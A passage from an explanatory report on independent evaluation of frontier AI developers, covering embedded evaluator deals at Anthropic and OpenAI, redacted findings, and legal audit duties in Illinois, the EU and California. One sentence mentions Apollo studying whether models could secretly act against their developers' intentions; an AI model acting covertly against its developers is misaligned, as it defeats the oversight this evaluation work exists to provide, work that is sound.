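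Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. By mid-October, Anthropic had also given six METR researchers employee-level access, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed this but said that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab.

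A separate METR study shows that a developer can still keep important findings from the public. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" because the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's statement that the cuts included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Readers therefore have to take those conclusions largely on trust, although Anthropic's reasons for the cuts are plausible.

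OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly act against their developers' intentions. thezvi sets out Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request cuts because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

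That last right is valuable because it lets readers see where the evidence is incomplete. But thezvi argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise, since OpenAI gives each group the access it needs for its assessment rather than general employee-level access. Employees' willingness to talk also matters. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious about speaking to evaluators.

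### Audits required by law

A company can end a voluntary arrangement, which is one argument for a legal duty. Charnock and colleagues already counted Illinois's SB 315 among the regulatory requirements for outside evaluation in September 2026. SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. They must also hire a third party to audit their compliance each year.

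Outsiders could learn from such an audit whether a company has the framework that the law requires. But under the wording that Charnock and colleagues quote, an auditor might find full compliance without ever attacking a safeguard. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to the tests described in earlier sections, because its signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their models.

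California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. The registry could help outsiders check who carried out an audit, but they would still need the audit report to find out what the auditor tested and what the company withheld.
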